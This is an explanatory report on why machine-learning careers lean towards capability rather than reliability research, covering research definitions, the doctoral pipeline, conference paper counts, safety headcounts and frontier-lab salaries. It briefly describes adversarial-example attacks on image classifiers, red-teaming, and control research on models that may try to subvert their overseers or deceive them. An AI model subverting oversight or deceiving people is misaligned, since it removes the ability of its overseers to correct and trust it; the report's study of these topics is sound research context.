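# Why careers in machine learning favour capability research over reliability research, and what would change the balance

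## What are capability research and reliability research, and how do people enter them?

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. It underlies the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that translate text, write code, recognise images and hold conversations. People trained in it can work on making these systems more capable or on making them reliable, and most work on capability.

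Capability research aims mainly to make AI systems do more tasks, or do them better or more cheaply. Reliability research aims mainly to make AI systems behave as intended, or to show whether they do. AI safety research is the part of reliability research that aims to prevent serious harm from AI, though people disagree about what it includes.

Training a larger language model is a clear example of capability research. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A team that wants a better model adds parameters, collects more text and gets the computing power needed for training. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of one. Doubling both the parameters and the text therefore quadruples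 the computation. The team then tests the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions, and considers the project a success if the score goes up.

A reliability project might begin with a model that somebody else has trained to label photographs. The researcher takes a photograph x that the model labels correctly, calculates how the model's error L would change with each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the error: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). The new picture looks the same to a person. If the model labels it differently, the researcher has found a failure. Repeating the test on many pictures gives a failure rate but does not change what the model can do. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, describe a famous early result in which a classifier confidently labelled imperceptibly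 altered pictures of a school bus and a white dog as ostriches.

Many projects serve both aims. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people preferred. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces how this method began as a safety topic and became standard practice across machine learning. Ren and colleagues point out that the two aims overlap here because people prefer an intelligent assistant. Every count of researchers, papers or money therefore depends on how the person counting separates the two kinds of research.

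Definitions of AI safety research differ a good deal. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts any work focused on getting AI systems to perform their intended functions, with minimal side effects, in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness, explainability, bias and testing, but excludes papers that improve accuracy or efficiency in general. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, uses the term only for work on highly capable systems and puts work on the robustness and explanation of narrower models in a separate category. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also separates safety from reliability and explainability.

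These schemes all sort work by subject. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) instead sorts it by effect, and counts work as safety research if it improves safety relative to general capabilities. Ren and colleagues measure something similar for benchmarks. They score a set of models on ordinary capability benchmarks and reduce the scores to one number per model (its position on the first principal component, the direction along which the models differ most). They then check how closely the models' ranking on a safety benchmark follows their ranking on that number. Where the two rankings nearly match, a developer can raise the "safety" score just by training a larger model. This method is useful for checking a benchmark but little help in classifying a job or a doctoral topic, because the results do not exist yet. It is more practical to classify careers by the main aim of the work, although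 anyone can declare an aim.

### The branches of reliability research

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when inputs are unusual, shifted or chosen by an attacker. Researchers look for inputs that break a model, such as the altered photographs, or for ways of tampering with its training data, and then change the training so that the same trick no longer works. They need machine learning, statistics and optimisation, and a background in computer security helps.

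Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine-checked proof, that a system meets a written specification. A proof can show that a model correctly labels every picture within a distance ε of a photograph, whereas a thousand failed attacks do not show that the next one will fail. One way to get such a proof is to write the property in logic and have software compute the range of values each layer of the model can produce across all those pictures. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the property holds. The weak point is the specification, since nobody knows how to write "gives good medical advice" in logic. Students need logic, programming-language theory and practice with proof software, but a machine learning degree may include none of these.

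Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Anyone who has the model can read its parameters, but making sense of them is hard, as Toner and Acharya note. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that match a recognisable concept, then suppress or strengthen a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers need linear algebra, programming and the habits of an experimental scientist.

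Alignment researchers try to get systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Developers usually train a model to maximise some measurable score, but a model can score well without doing what they wanted. One response is reward learning, in which the model also has to learn what its objective should be. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety technical research* separates empirical safety work, which requires strong programming and machine-learning engineering skills, from theoretical work, where researchers spend much of their time proving theorems about systems that may not exist yet.

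Reliability research requires much the same training as capability research, except in verification and the more theoretical parts of alignment. Someone with a new doctorate in machine learning can usually enter either field, so a lack of skills cannot fully explain why capability research attracts more people.

### The stages of a research career

The talent pipeline is the training, selection and hiring through which students become working researchers. Official reports and careers guides, mostly American, describe how selection works at each stage, but they do not measure how much any stage pushes people towards capability or reliability research.

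Undergraduates can choose only from the courses their department offers. According to the US National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), very few departments teach students about research or graduate school until near the end of the degree, when it may be too late to gain the experience that doctoral programmes look for. Students get this experience mainly through research placements. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computing research, pays professors to host summer students on a topic in the professor's own field, or lets them add students to a grant they already hold, so the professor largely determines the student's first research topic. Places are scarce because funding and professors' time are limited.

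The next step is a doctoral place, and in many computer science departments individual professors decide who joins their laboratories. According to the National Academies, these professors consider grades, letters of recommendation, earlier research, how well the applicant's interests fit their own, and whether they have money for another student. Other departments decide centrally. The University of Washington combines the two approaches. Professors in each research area review applicants together and advance only those whom at least one professor will argue for. An applicant who wants to work on formal verification will struggle to get into a department where no professor of the subject has room for another student.

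Funding narrows the topic further. Many students are paid from a professor's grant through research assistantships, so they work on what the funder agreed to pay for. The US Departments of Energy and Defense can be quite specific about the work they fund, while the National Science Foundation is generally less so. Fellowships leave students the most freedom. The supervisor's influence may also last beyond the degree. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) reviews earlier findings that link supervisors with strong publication records to students who later open up their own topics. This association could come from a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that arises because a programme, or here a sought-after professor, chose people who already differed.

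Many students take internships in a university group or at a company. The host chooses interns based on their code, papers and references, and usually sets the project. 80,000 Hours warns that an internship specifically in AI safety may offer less mentoring and make it harder to publish.

When students start submitting papers, other researchers in the field begin to judge their work as reviewers. The student and supervisor choose what to submit, and the reviewers recommend what a conference should accept. They look for novelty, sound method and convincing results, which in machine learning often means a better score on a benchmark. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, another guide on LessWrong, ranks a paper in the main programme of a top conference (NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR) above one at a workshop, and first authorship above a later place in the author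 list.

University committees hiring for a first job read publication lists, letters and research plans. Companies give more weight to practical ability. According to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, if their interests matched the team's. A hiring manager at Anthropic would interview anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library in a few weeks. A capability team could use the same tests. A doctorate matters more for research leads, who choose the projects, than for the contributors who carry them out.

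Switching later depends partly on finding an employer or funder willing to pay the researcher during retraining. The *Roadmap* describes two common cases, scientists from fields such as physics who have done research but little coding, and software engineers who have coded but done little research. It estimates that moving into AI safety takes several months if all goes well, and usually a year or more. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and the training organisation BlueDot offer grants to support people during this period.

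### Routes that bypass the doctorate

One way to enter is through an engineering job. A software engineer moves into machine-learning engineering, joins a research team as a contributor and sometimes ends up leading projects, since the boundary between engineer and researcher has blurred at some large companies. Hiring managers choose candidates based on what they can build. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people may gain this experience in jobs that advance capabilities. Some of them will presumably stay in those jobs.

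Short fellowships are the other way in. The *Roadmap* suggests starting with introductory courses at BlueDot, then taking ARENA, a month-long boot camp in language model engineering. Next come part-time online projects such as SPAR, where a senior scientist mentors a small team, and then full-time, paid fellowships. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which runs for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, according to its *Autumn 2026* announcement. Its mentors come from nonprofits and from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In summer 2026 the programme replaced separate reviews within each research stream with a central review of applications, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* Mentors later rate the fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety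 and commitment to the mission.

These programmes have few formal requirements, but competition makes them harder to enter. Anthropic says applicants to its fellowship do not need a doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers, and MATS says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that the typical person admitted to a full-time fellowship is already the first author of a paper at a leading conference, or has an equivalent record. Someone with that record might well have found a research job anyway. Some places also lead to work other than reliability research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in machine-learning systems and performance, and in reinforcement learning, as well as those in safety and security.

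### Four explanations and what each predicts

The usual explanations for why people choose capability research are pay and jobs, recognition, funding, and the supply of trained people. Proving any of them would require knowing what a person would have done without the job, grant or programme in question, and records of who went where do not show this. But each explanation predicts a pattern, and some of the predicted patterns conflict.

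If pay and job availability explain why people choose capability research over reliability research, capability research should offer people with the same skills better-paid or more plentiful posts, and they should switch fields when that changes. The National Academies cite evidence that doctoral students who prefer industry care more about pay, while those who prefer academia care more about autonomy and fundamental questions. Salary should therefore influence the choice most among students heading for companies. If reliability teams at those companies pay just as well, salary can't explain the choice, but a shortage of reliability posts still could.

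Academics also work for credit, awards and reputation. If recognition leads them to choose capability research, capability papers should receive more citations, prizes and conference places than reliability papers of equal quality. Researchers should also lean towards capability even when their pay would not change, as with tenured professors. It is hard to compare papers of equal quality, and a raw gap in citations might mean only that more people work on capability and cite one another.

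The funding explanation predicts that researchers will choose topics that have grants. A new grant programme for reliability should increase the number of doctoral students in the subject within a few years, and until the money arrives, reliability professors should be turning away good applicants. Any test of this has to account for relabelling, in which a professor describes existing work in the funder's new vocabulary without changing it.

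If there were a shortage of trained people, employers would have money and open posts, but the posts would stay empty or go to people who need long retraining, and pay for the scarce skills would rise. The shortage could outlast its cause, because a doctorate takes years, and the National Academies expect the supply of labour in fast-growing areas such as AI always to lag behind demand. Many qualified applicants for every post would count against this explanation, but only at that level of seniority. 80,000 Hours blames the difficulty of getting a job in AI safety on a shortage of managers. If that is right, the shortage of senior people looks to newcomers like a shortage of jobs.

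## How unequal are the two, and is the gap closing?

Capability research is still the much larger field, but AI safety research has grown from almost nothing to about one in twelve papers at the leading machine learning conferences. It is less certain that reliability research as a whole has grown as much, because broader counts show slower growth or none. None of these figures show why researchers chose one field over the other.

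### Safety papers at the leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is for work on the most capable models and on failures of alignment. It contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

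| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of papers grew about 25-fold in seven years, with most of the rise after 2023. The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout, so a general loosening of standards does not explain the rise. The three conferences have similar safety shares, so adding NeurIPS 2026 will probably change the number of papers much more than the percentage.

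Silva found nearly the same curve in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, which include these three as well as venues for language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers made up 0.5% of the total in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the two studies share many papers and both used classifiers from the DeepSeek family. Silva checked the labels against those from Gemma, a model from another family. They matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. Most papers pass the second test, so two models would often agree on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the researchers then read the disputed cases and sided with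 the original label in 96 of 131. The upward trend looks solid, but a share of 6% could easily be 5% or 7%.

Four topics account for 73% of the safety papers in the LessWrong study. Interpretability has 657 papers, alignment training 457, adversarial robustness 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures) 286. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Only nine papers are about control, the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. The study's 17 topics do not include formal verification.

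Few of the papers study AI systems in use. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% drew on evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited one. Among ethics papers, both of the latter shares were close to 5%. Silva found only 28 papers (1.3% of the safety total) on control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. The LessWrong study found 101 (about 4%) on the same topics. But conference proceedings miss some of this work, because much safety research comes out as workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts.

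### A rising share and a widening gap

Reliability research can gain share and still fall further behind capability research in number of papers. Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers, 2 on reliability and 98 on capability. Some years later it accepts 400, with 32 on reliability and 368 on capability. Reliability's share has risen from 2% to 8%, but the gap has grown from 96 papers to 336.

In general, if reliability has a share s of N papers, capability leads by N(1 − 2s) papers. When that share rises from s₀ to s₁, the lead still widens if the total number of papers grows by a factor of more than (1 − 2s₀)/(1 − 2s₁). In the example, that factor is 0.96/0.84, or about 1.14, so 15% growth would have been enough to widen it.

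The gap between safety papers and other papers also widened at the real conferences. In 2019 they accepted 9 safety papers and 2,692 others, a difference of 2,683. In 2025 they accepted 744 safety papers and 11,505 others, a difference of 10,761. The other papers include work on general reliability and fairness, so capability research leads by less than these differences. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose by 374 and the number of other papers by 2,970. Safety papers made up about 11% of the growth, and would have to make up half for the gap to stop widening.

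The ratio moved the opposite way, from 299 other papers for each safety paper in 2019 to 15 in 2025. The ratio is the better guide to careers because it shows how researchers divide their effort among topics. It is also the better measure if each new capability brings new failures to look for. If safety is instead a fixed list of problems, the number of people working on them is what matters, and that has risen too. A widening difference in paper counts is therefore weak evidence that the imbalance is getting worse.

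### Does the rise hold for reliability research as a whole?

The LessWrong study's yearly figures cover only its safety class, so they miss much of reliability research. Other counts give a rough idea of reliability research as a whole.

Silva counts AI ethics separately from safety and defines it as research on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Together, the two made up 352 of 6,946 papers (5.1%) in 2020 and 2,495 of 20,160 (12.4%) in 2025. The combined share grew 2.4-fold, while safety's share alone grew about 13-fold. The combined share is an imperfect measure of reliability research because it leaves out work on robustness and explanation for narrower systems, and includes ethics papers on subjects such as copyright that have little to do with whether a system works as intended.

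For its *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI searched the papers of six conferences for keywords about privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The number of matching papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but the conferences grew about as fast, and the share at the general ones stayed near 8%.

The keyword search probably misses a good deal of recent work. For 2025 it counted 641 security and safety papers at six conferences, whereas the language-model classifier found 744 safety papers at only three of them. Some of the missing papers may be about interpretability, which HAI could have filed under transparency. A fixed list of keywords will also miss some papers as the field's terms change.

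HAI's figures for 2019 include 162 papers on security and safety, compared with nine in the LessWrong study. Many people were already doing reliability research, but little of it concerned the advanced systems that the study's narrower definition requires.

Part of the growth in safety papers may come from reliability researchers changing subject. Under Silva's definitions, a paper on attacks that fool an image classifier belongs to reliability, while a paper on attacks that fool a highly capable language model belongs to safety. A robustness researcher who switched from one to the other would change category while pursuing the same aim. Silva also compared the labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of 102,329 papers at twelve conferences that counts robustness and explainability as safety. The ethics labels agreed closely,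 but the safety labels did not, because the two studies defined safety differently.

Reliability's overall share has probably risen since 2019, but far less than 25-fold. Measuring the change precisely would require one definition that covers robustness, verification and explainability for every kind of system, applied consistently to each year's papers.

### Who wrote the additional safety papers?

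The LessWrong study also looked for signs that the organised AI safety community had supported the safety papers. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and a language model then checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers whose full text the search could retrieve had one.

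Nine papers are too few for a useful baseline, since a single paper changes the result by 11 percentage points. Combining all the years before 2026 gives a better one. Of roughly 2,300 papers in total, about 600 had a link to a listed organisation. Before 2026 the figure was about 450 of 1,350, or a third, and in 2026 it was about 150 of 950, or a sixth. The linked share therefore seems to have halved.

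The number of AI safety papers with a link to an organisation that specialises in the field rose from 5 to 150, while the number without one rose from 4 to 804. Papers without a link made up about 85% of the increase. Most people who now publish on AI safety at these conferences apparently do so without a post, fellowship or grant from one of these organisations. This counts against the idea that researchers will enter the field only if a dedicated safety funder pays them.

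Those organisations may have had more influence than the search results suggest. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations and could find only names on its list. Someone who completed a safety fellowship and then began a doctorate on a government grant would usually count as an outsider, as would a professor who took up a problem after reading a safety organisation's paper. Estimating how much growth would have happened without the specialist organisations requires knowing what these authors would have worked on otherwise, which a search of acknowledgements cannot show.

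Some of the new authors may live far from the listed organisations. Stanford HAI counted 812 papers on responsible AI with Chinese authors in 2025, up from 322 a year earlier, while the American figure fell from 788 to 394. Part of such a large change in one year may be due to how the index assigns papers to countries. Even so, growth in Chinese universities would tend to add safety papers without adding many links to the listed organisations, which are mostly Western.

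### The wider research literature

Conferences such as NeurIPS publish only a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) covers much more, counting English-language articles of all kinds and using a broad definition of safety. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, researchers published about 1.2 million AI articles between 2017 and 2022, and about 2% of them concerned safety. Output on safety grew by 315% over those years, against 121% for AI as a whole, so safety's share must have nearly doubled. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, again around 2% of the total.

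The newest figures cover 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and imply that about 3% of AI articles are about safety. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. It also lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. In the same tables, safety accounts for 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones.

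The step from 2% to 3% may not be real growth, because ETO changed its data between editions. The earlier edition attributed 30% of 45,000 safety articles to American authors, or about 13,500. The newer one attributes only 11,829 to them, even though it covers 2024 instead of 2018 and American output was rising. Better information about authors' affiliations could explain the drop, and the set of articles may also have changed.

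ETO's 3% is lower than the conference share of 8.3% mainly because the two figures cover different years. ETO pools six years ending in 2024, whereas 8.3% is the figure for 2026 alone. From 2019 to 2024, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, which is lower than ETO's share.

The remaining difference comes from definitions and from the kinds of articles included. ETO uses a much broader definition of safety, which raises safety's share. But it also includes a huge applied literature in its total, which lowers the share. Roughly a tenth of all English-language AI articles are about medical uses, for example, and many of those would never appear at NeurIPS.

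ETO calls its numbers estimates, and its method also leaves room for error. *How we define AI safety* describes how analysts first labelled a sample of articles by hand. The team then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. They used these rules to label a much larger set, then trained a classifier on that set to label everything else. When only about 3% of articles belong to a category, even a low error rate can change the count substantially. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in every hundred other articles, it would add about 18,000 to a count of 56,000.

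### How many people work on AI safety?

Papers are an indirect measure of careers, since one person can write several and publish on both capability and reliability. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, estimates the workforce instead, with about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research in 2025 and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full working time, or the same amount shared among several people. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

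The author listed organisations and estimated the safety staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, calling the final number for each "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 entries. The UK's AI Security Institute has the most safety staff, with an estimated 50 full-time equivalents, followed by Anthropic with 40, the testing organisation METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and the training organisation Apart Research with 30 each. OpenAI has 15.

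The total has doubled since 2022 partly because the 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. But the field also grew. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the 600 technical FTEs, although some of those people presumably came from older safety groups.

The total is probably too low. It leaves out university researchers who work on robustness or testing outside any listed group, and company staff who spend only part of their time on safety. One reader pointed out that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the figures for past years had gone up with each revision, and suggested that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But the author had also changed the method, which weakens this argument. The new method applies each organisation's present size to every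 past year, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This raises the figures for early years even if no additional staff have been found.

The same assumption overstates the early numbers, so the post's estimate that technical staff grew by 21% a year is too low. The separate estimates for 2022 and 2025 give a rate of about 26% a year, though some of that growth comes from the longer list.

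The definition of the field affects the count even more than the method does. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on what it calls iterative alignment, mostly in company teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. Adding them to the 600 would nearly double the field. Whether they belong there is debatable, since their work makes models both better behaved and more useful to customers.

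There appears to be no comparable count of capability researchers. Companies don't publish staff numbers by research aim, and a university group may work on both capability and safety. Ratios such as "a hundred capability researchers for every safety researcher" are therefore guesses. A reader of the headcount post inferred from another chart that the capability workforce was growing by 30% to 40% a year, which would mean that safety was growing more slowly. But the safety growth rate is too uncertain to confirm this.

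Between 2022 and 2025 the number of technical safety staff roughly doubled, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than 15-fold, from 48 to 744. To account for this alone, people at the listed organisations would have had to write about eight times as many papers per person. Most of the new papers probably came from people outside the list, including researchers whose existing subjects now count as safety. The search of acknowledgements also suggests this.

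### What is known inside companies

Companies employ many of the people who leave universities with machine learning skills, but company publications are a poor guide to the work those people do. Judged by publications alone, large technology companies put a larger share of their effort into safety than the field as a whole. Under ETO's broad definition, Microsoft published 326 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, about 7% of the 4,641 AI articles ETO counted for the company. The share was also about 7% at Meta, about 8% at Amazon and 3.4% at Alibaba, compared with 3% worldwide.

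*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a post from the same community of forums, examined three frontier labs using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. A language model classified each one from its title. Curves fitted to each company's safety share over time rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for Google DeepMind, and fell clearly for Anthropic. The three companies can't be ranked firmly because the 90% confidence intervals for their estimates overlapped or nearly did.

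The trend for Anthropic may come from where it publishes. A reader noted that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the study had not searched. Counting posts also gives a product announcement the same weight as a year-long research project. OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does.

A more basic problem with any count of company publications is that it will tend to overstate safety's share of the work. Frontier labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors could use it. They have less reason to hold back safety findings. Google DeepMind, however, also publishes a lot of research on scientific applications, which lowers its safety share without revealing anything about its work on language models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that industry now produces more than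 90% of notable AI models, and that developers increasingly withhold the training code, dataset size and parameter count.

Staff numbers avoid this problem, though outsiders can only estimate them. Arb Research used public information to estimate the share of all staff who work in safety teams at five large AI companies. The share was less than 5% at the company where it was highest and less than 1% at the one where it was lowest. These percentages don't give the ratio of capability to safety researchers, because the remaining staff include salespeople, lawyers and product engineers. A company with 4% of its staff in safety could have three capability researchers for each safety researcher, or it could have ten.

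## How do pay, jobs and computing power steer graduates?

Most people who finish a computing doctorate in the United States go into industry. Frontier labs advertise much higher salaries than universities and government, but within each lab the salaries for capability and reliability research are similar. Pay can therefore help explain why researchers join these labs, but it explains much less about what they work on there.

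### Where new doctorates go

In its annual Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association asks computing departments in the US and Canada where their new doctoral graduates went. For 2025, American departments reported 2,093 new doctoral graduates and knew the type of employer for 1,515. Of that group, 61.7% went into industry, 32.2% into academia and 2.9% into government. The departments did not know what the other 578 were doing. Industry's share of all 2,093 would be 72% if all of those 578 had joined companies, and 45% if none had.

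Industry's share also moves a lot from year to year. In the 63 departments that supplied full figures every year, it fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Graduates' tastes are unlikely to change that fast, so changes in hiring are a likelier cause. The National Academies report that many universities froze hiring in 2020 and 2021 while technology companies expanded, and that some graduates who would otherwise have become academics may have joined companies instead. But the National Academies also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the figures for 2021 to 2023.

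Over a longer period, industry's share of new doctoral graduates with a definite job, excluding postdocs, rose only slightly, from 68.8% in 2013 to 71.3% in 2023. The number going to industry still grew from 536 to 974, because universities awarded more doctorates.

Companies also attract graduates from well outside machine learning. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) breaks down the 2023–24 graduates' destinations by specialty. The table shows machine learning beside three specialties that supply skills for reliability research. The percentages include only graduates whose employer type the departments knew.

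| Specialty | Employer type known | Industry, all posts | Industry, research posts | Tenure-track posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 497 | 308 (62%) | 229 (46%) | 44 (9%) |
| Software engineering | 55 | 35 (64%) | 8 (15%) | 8 (15%) |
| Security | 98 | 50 (51%) | 26 (27%) | 24 (24%) |
| Programming languages and compilers | 55 | 27 (49%) | 12 (22%) | 5 (9%) |
| All graduates | 1,711 | 921 (54%) | 604 (35%) | 224 (13%) |

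Software engineers went to industry at about the same rate as machine learning graduates, and hardware specialists went at a higher rate (28 of 39, or 72%). The rate for machine learning graduates was still higher than the rate for all other graduates combined, which was about 50%. Some of these groups are so small that a few people choosing differently would change the percentages noticeably.

The specialties differ more in the kind of industry job their graduates get. Among machine learning graduates whose industry post the departments could classify, 229 of 291 (79%) had a research post, compared with 8 of 31 (26%) in software engineering. A new PhD who specialises in software testing will therefore usually stop doing research on joining a company. Companies may have created few research posts in software engineering, or its graduates may prefer to build things. Either way, people with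 a background in testing or verification have fewer examples of a research career in industry to follow.

These figures show where people went but not what they did there, so the 62% doesn't measure how many chose capability research. Someone with a machine learning doctorate and a research post at a frontier lab might be training a larger model or looking for ways to break it, and the survey would count both the same way.

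About a third of machine learning graduates took academic jobs, but many of those jobs were temporary. Of the 160 graduates who took them, 44 had tenure-track posts and 68 had postdoctoral ones. For many graduates, the realistic alternative to a company is a few more years of insecure work at a university.

### Choosing between job offers

In economics, a compensating differential is the extra pay a job offers because it lacks something people want or includes something they dislike. Night shifts and dangerous work are the usual examples. A research job whose employer forbids publication should also pay more, other things being equal.

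Employers compete for the best scientists with both money and freedom, so a simple comparison of salaries could show that the researchers with the most freedom also earn the most. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) deals with this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and comparing the offers each one held, so differences in ability between people could not affect the result. Offers with more freedom to do and publish science came with lower salaries, a pattern that depended on comparing offers to the same person. This is unusually good evidence that employers can pay less when a job has other attractions, but it concerns biologists and freedom to publish, and the choice between capability and reliability may work differently.

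In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. Some wanted much more money to give up publishing, while others seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists asked for more to give up publishing because they cared more about it. The jobs were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when offered an actual salary.

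The same reasoning applies to choosing a research topic. Suppose someone would give up at most v dollars a year to work on reliability instead of capability. If the reliability job pays w_R and the capability job pays w_C, that person takes the reliability job whenever w_C − w_R is less than v.

In an invented example, a nonprofit offers $180,000 a year for reliability research and a frontier lab offers $400,000 for capability research, a gap of $220,000. Asha would give up $250,000 a year to work on reliability, Ben would give up $100,000, and Carla has no preference. Asha joins the nonprofit and the other two join the lab. To attract Ben, the nonprofit would have to pay slightly more than $300,000. If it pays equal salaries for equal work, Asha gets a raise too, and the wage bill rises from $180,000 to just over $600,000. Hiring Ben therefore costs the nonprofit just over $420,000 a year,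 more than the $400,000 the lab pays him.

A field can therefore fill its first posts with committed people at low salaries, but it may then have to pay more for each further post. If the lab also opens a reliability post at $400,000, though, Ben can take it without any sacrifice, and Asha may well apply too. How far pay steers people away from reliability research depends on whether the well-paid employers offer reliability jobs.

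There is little evidence on how many people resemble Asha, Ben or Carla. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about their desire for independence, publication, peer recognition and basic research. The National Academies cite this study on the importance of pay to students who prefer industry. But a taste for science is different from a taste for reliability, because a student who loves fundamental questions could find them in designing new models or in interpretability.

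Preferences also change during the doctorate. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes another study by the same two researchers, who surveyed 854 students at 39 American universities at the start of their doctorates and again three years later. At the start, 80% were interested in an academic career, and a third of those later lost interest entirely. According to the article, a lack of academic jobs was not the reason. A student may have largely decided before a company makes an offer, so people may wrongly attribute the choice to the salary.

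### Do frontier labs pay more for capability research?

Job advertisements allow a direct comparison of capability and reliability work. Three of them are for reliability posts. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) advertises a post in its safety department, and its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* advertises work on reducing harmful actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertises a post running experiments on how to understand and steer powerful models.

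Some roles focus on capability. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* role involves designing better model architectures, and its *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* role (2026) involves developing agents after their main training. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* role covers the main training. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* role (2026) is mixed, because the team trains models for capability, alignment and safety together.

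| Company | Post | Main aim | Online in 2026 | Annual salary, without equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | Reliability | April | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent post-training | Capability | April | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | Reliability | September | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Training | Capability | November | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | Reliability | March | $350,000–$500,000 |
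| Anthropic | Production post-training | Both | March | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capability | January | $340,000–$425,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capability | June | $350,000–$850,000 |

The fairest comparisons are between posts that a company advertised at about the same time. OpenAI published its two April advertisements five days apart, with identical salary ranges. Anthropic's two March advertisements, published on the same day, also have identical ranges, though one of the posts has mixed aims. In OpenAI's autumn advertisements, the safety post has a higher minimum but a lower maximum than the training post. The midpoints are $440,000 for the safety post and $450,000 for the training post.

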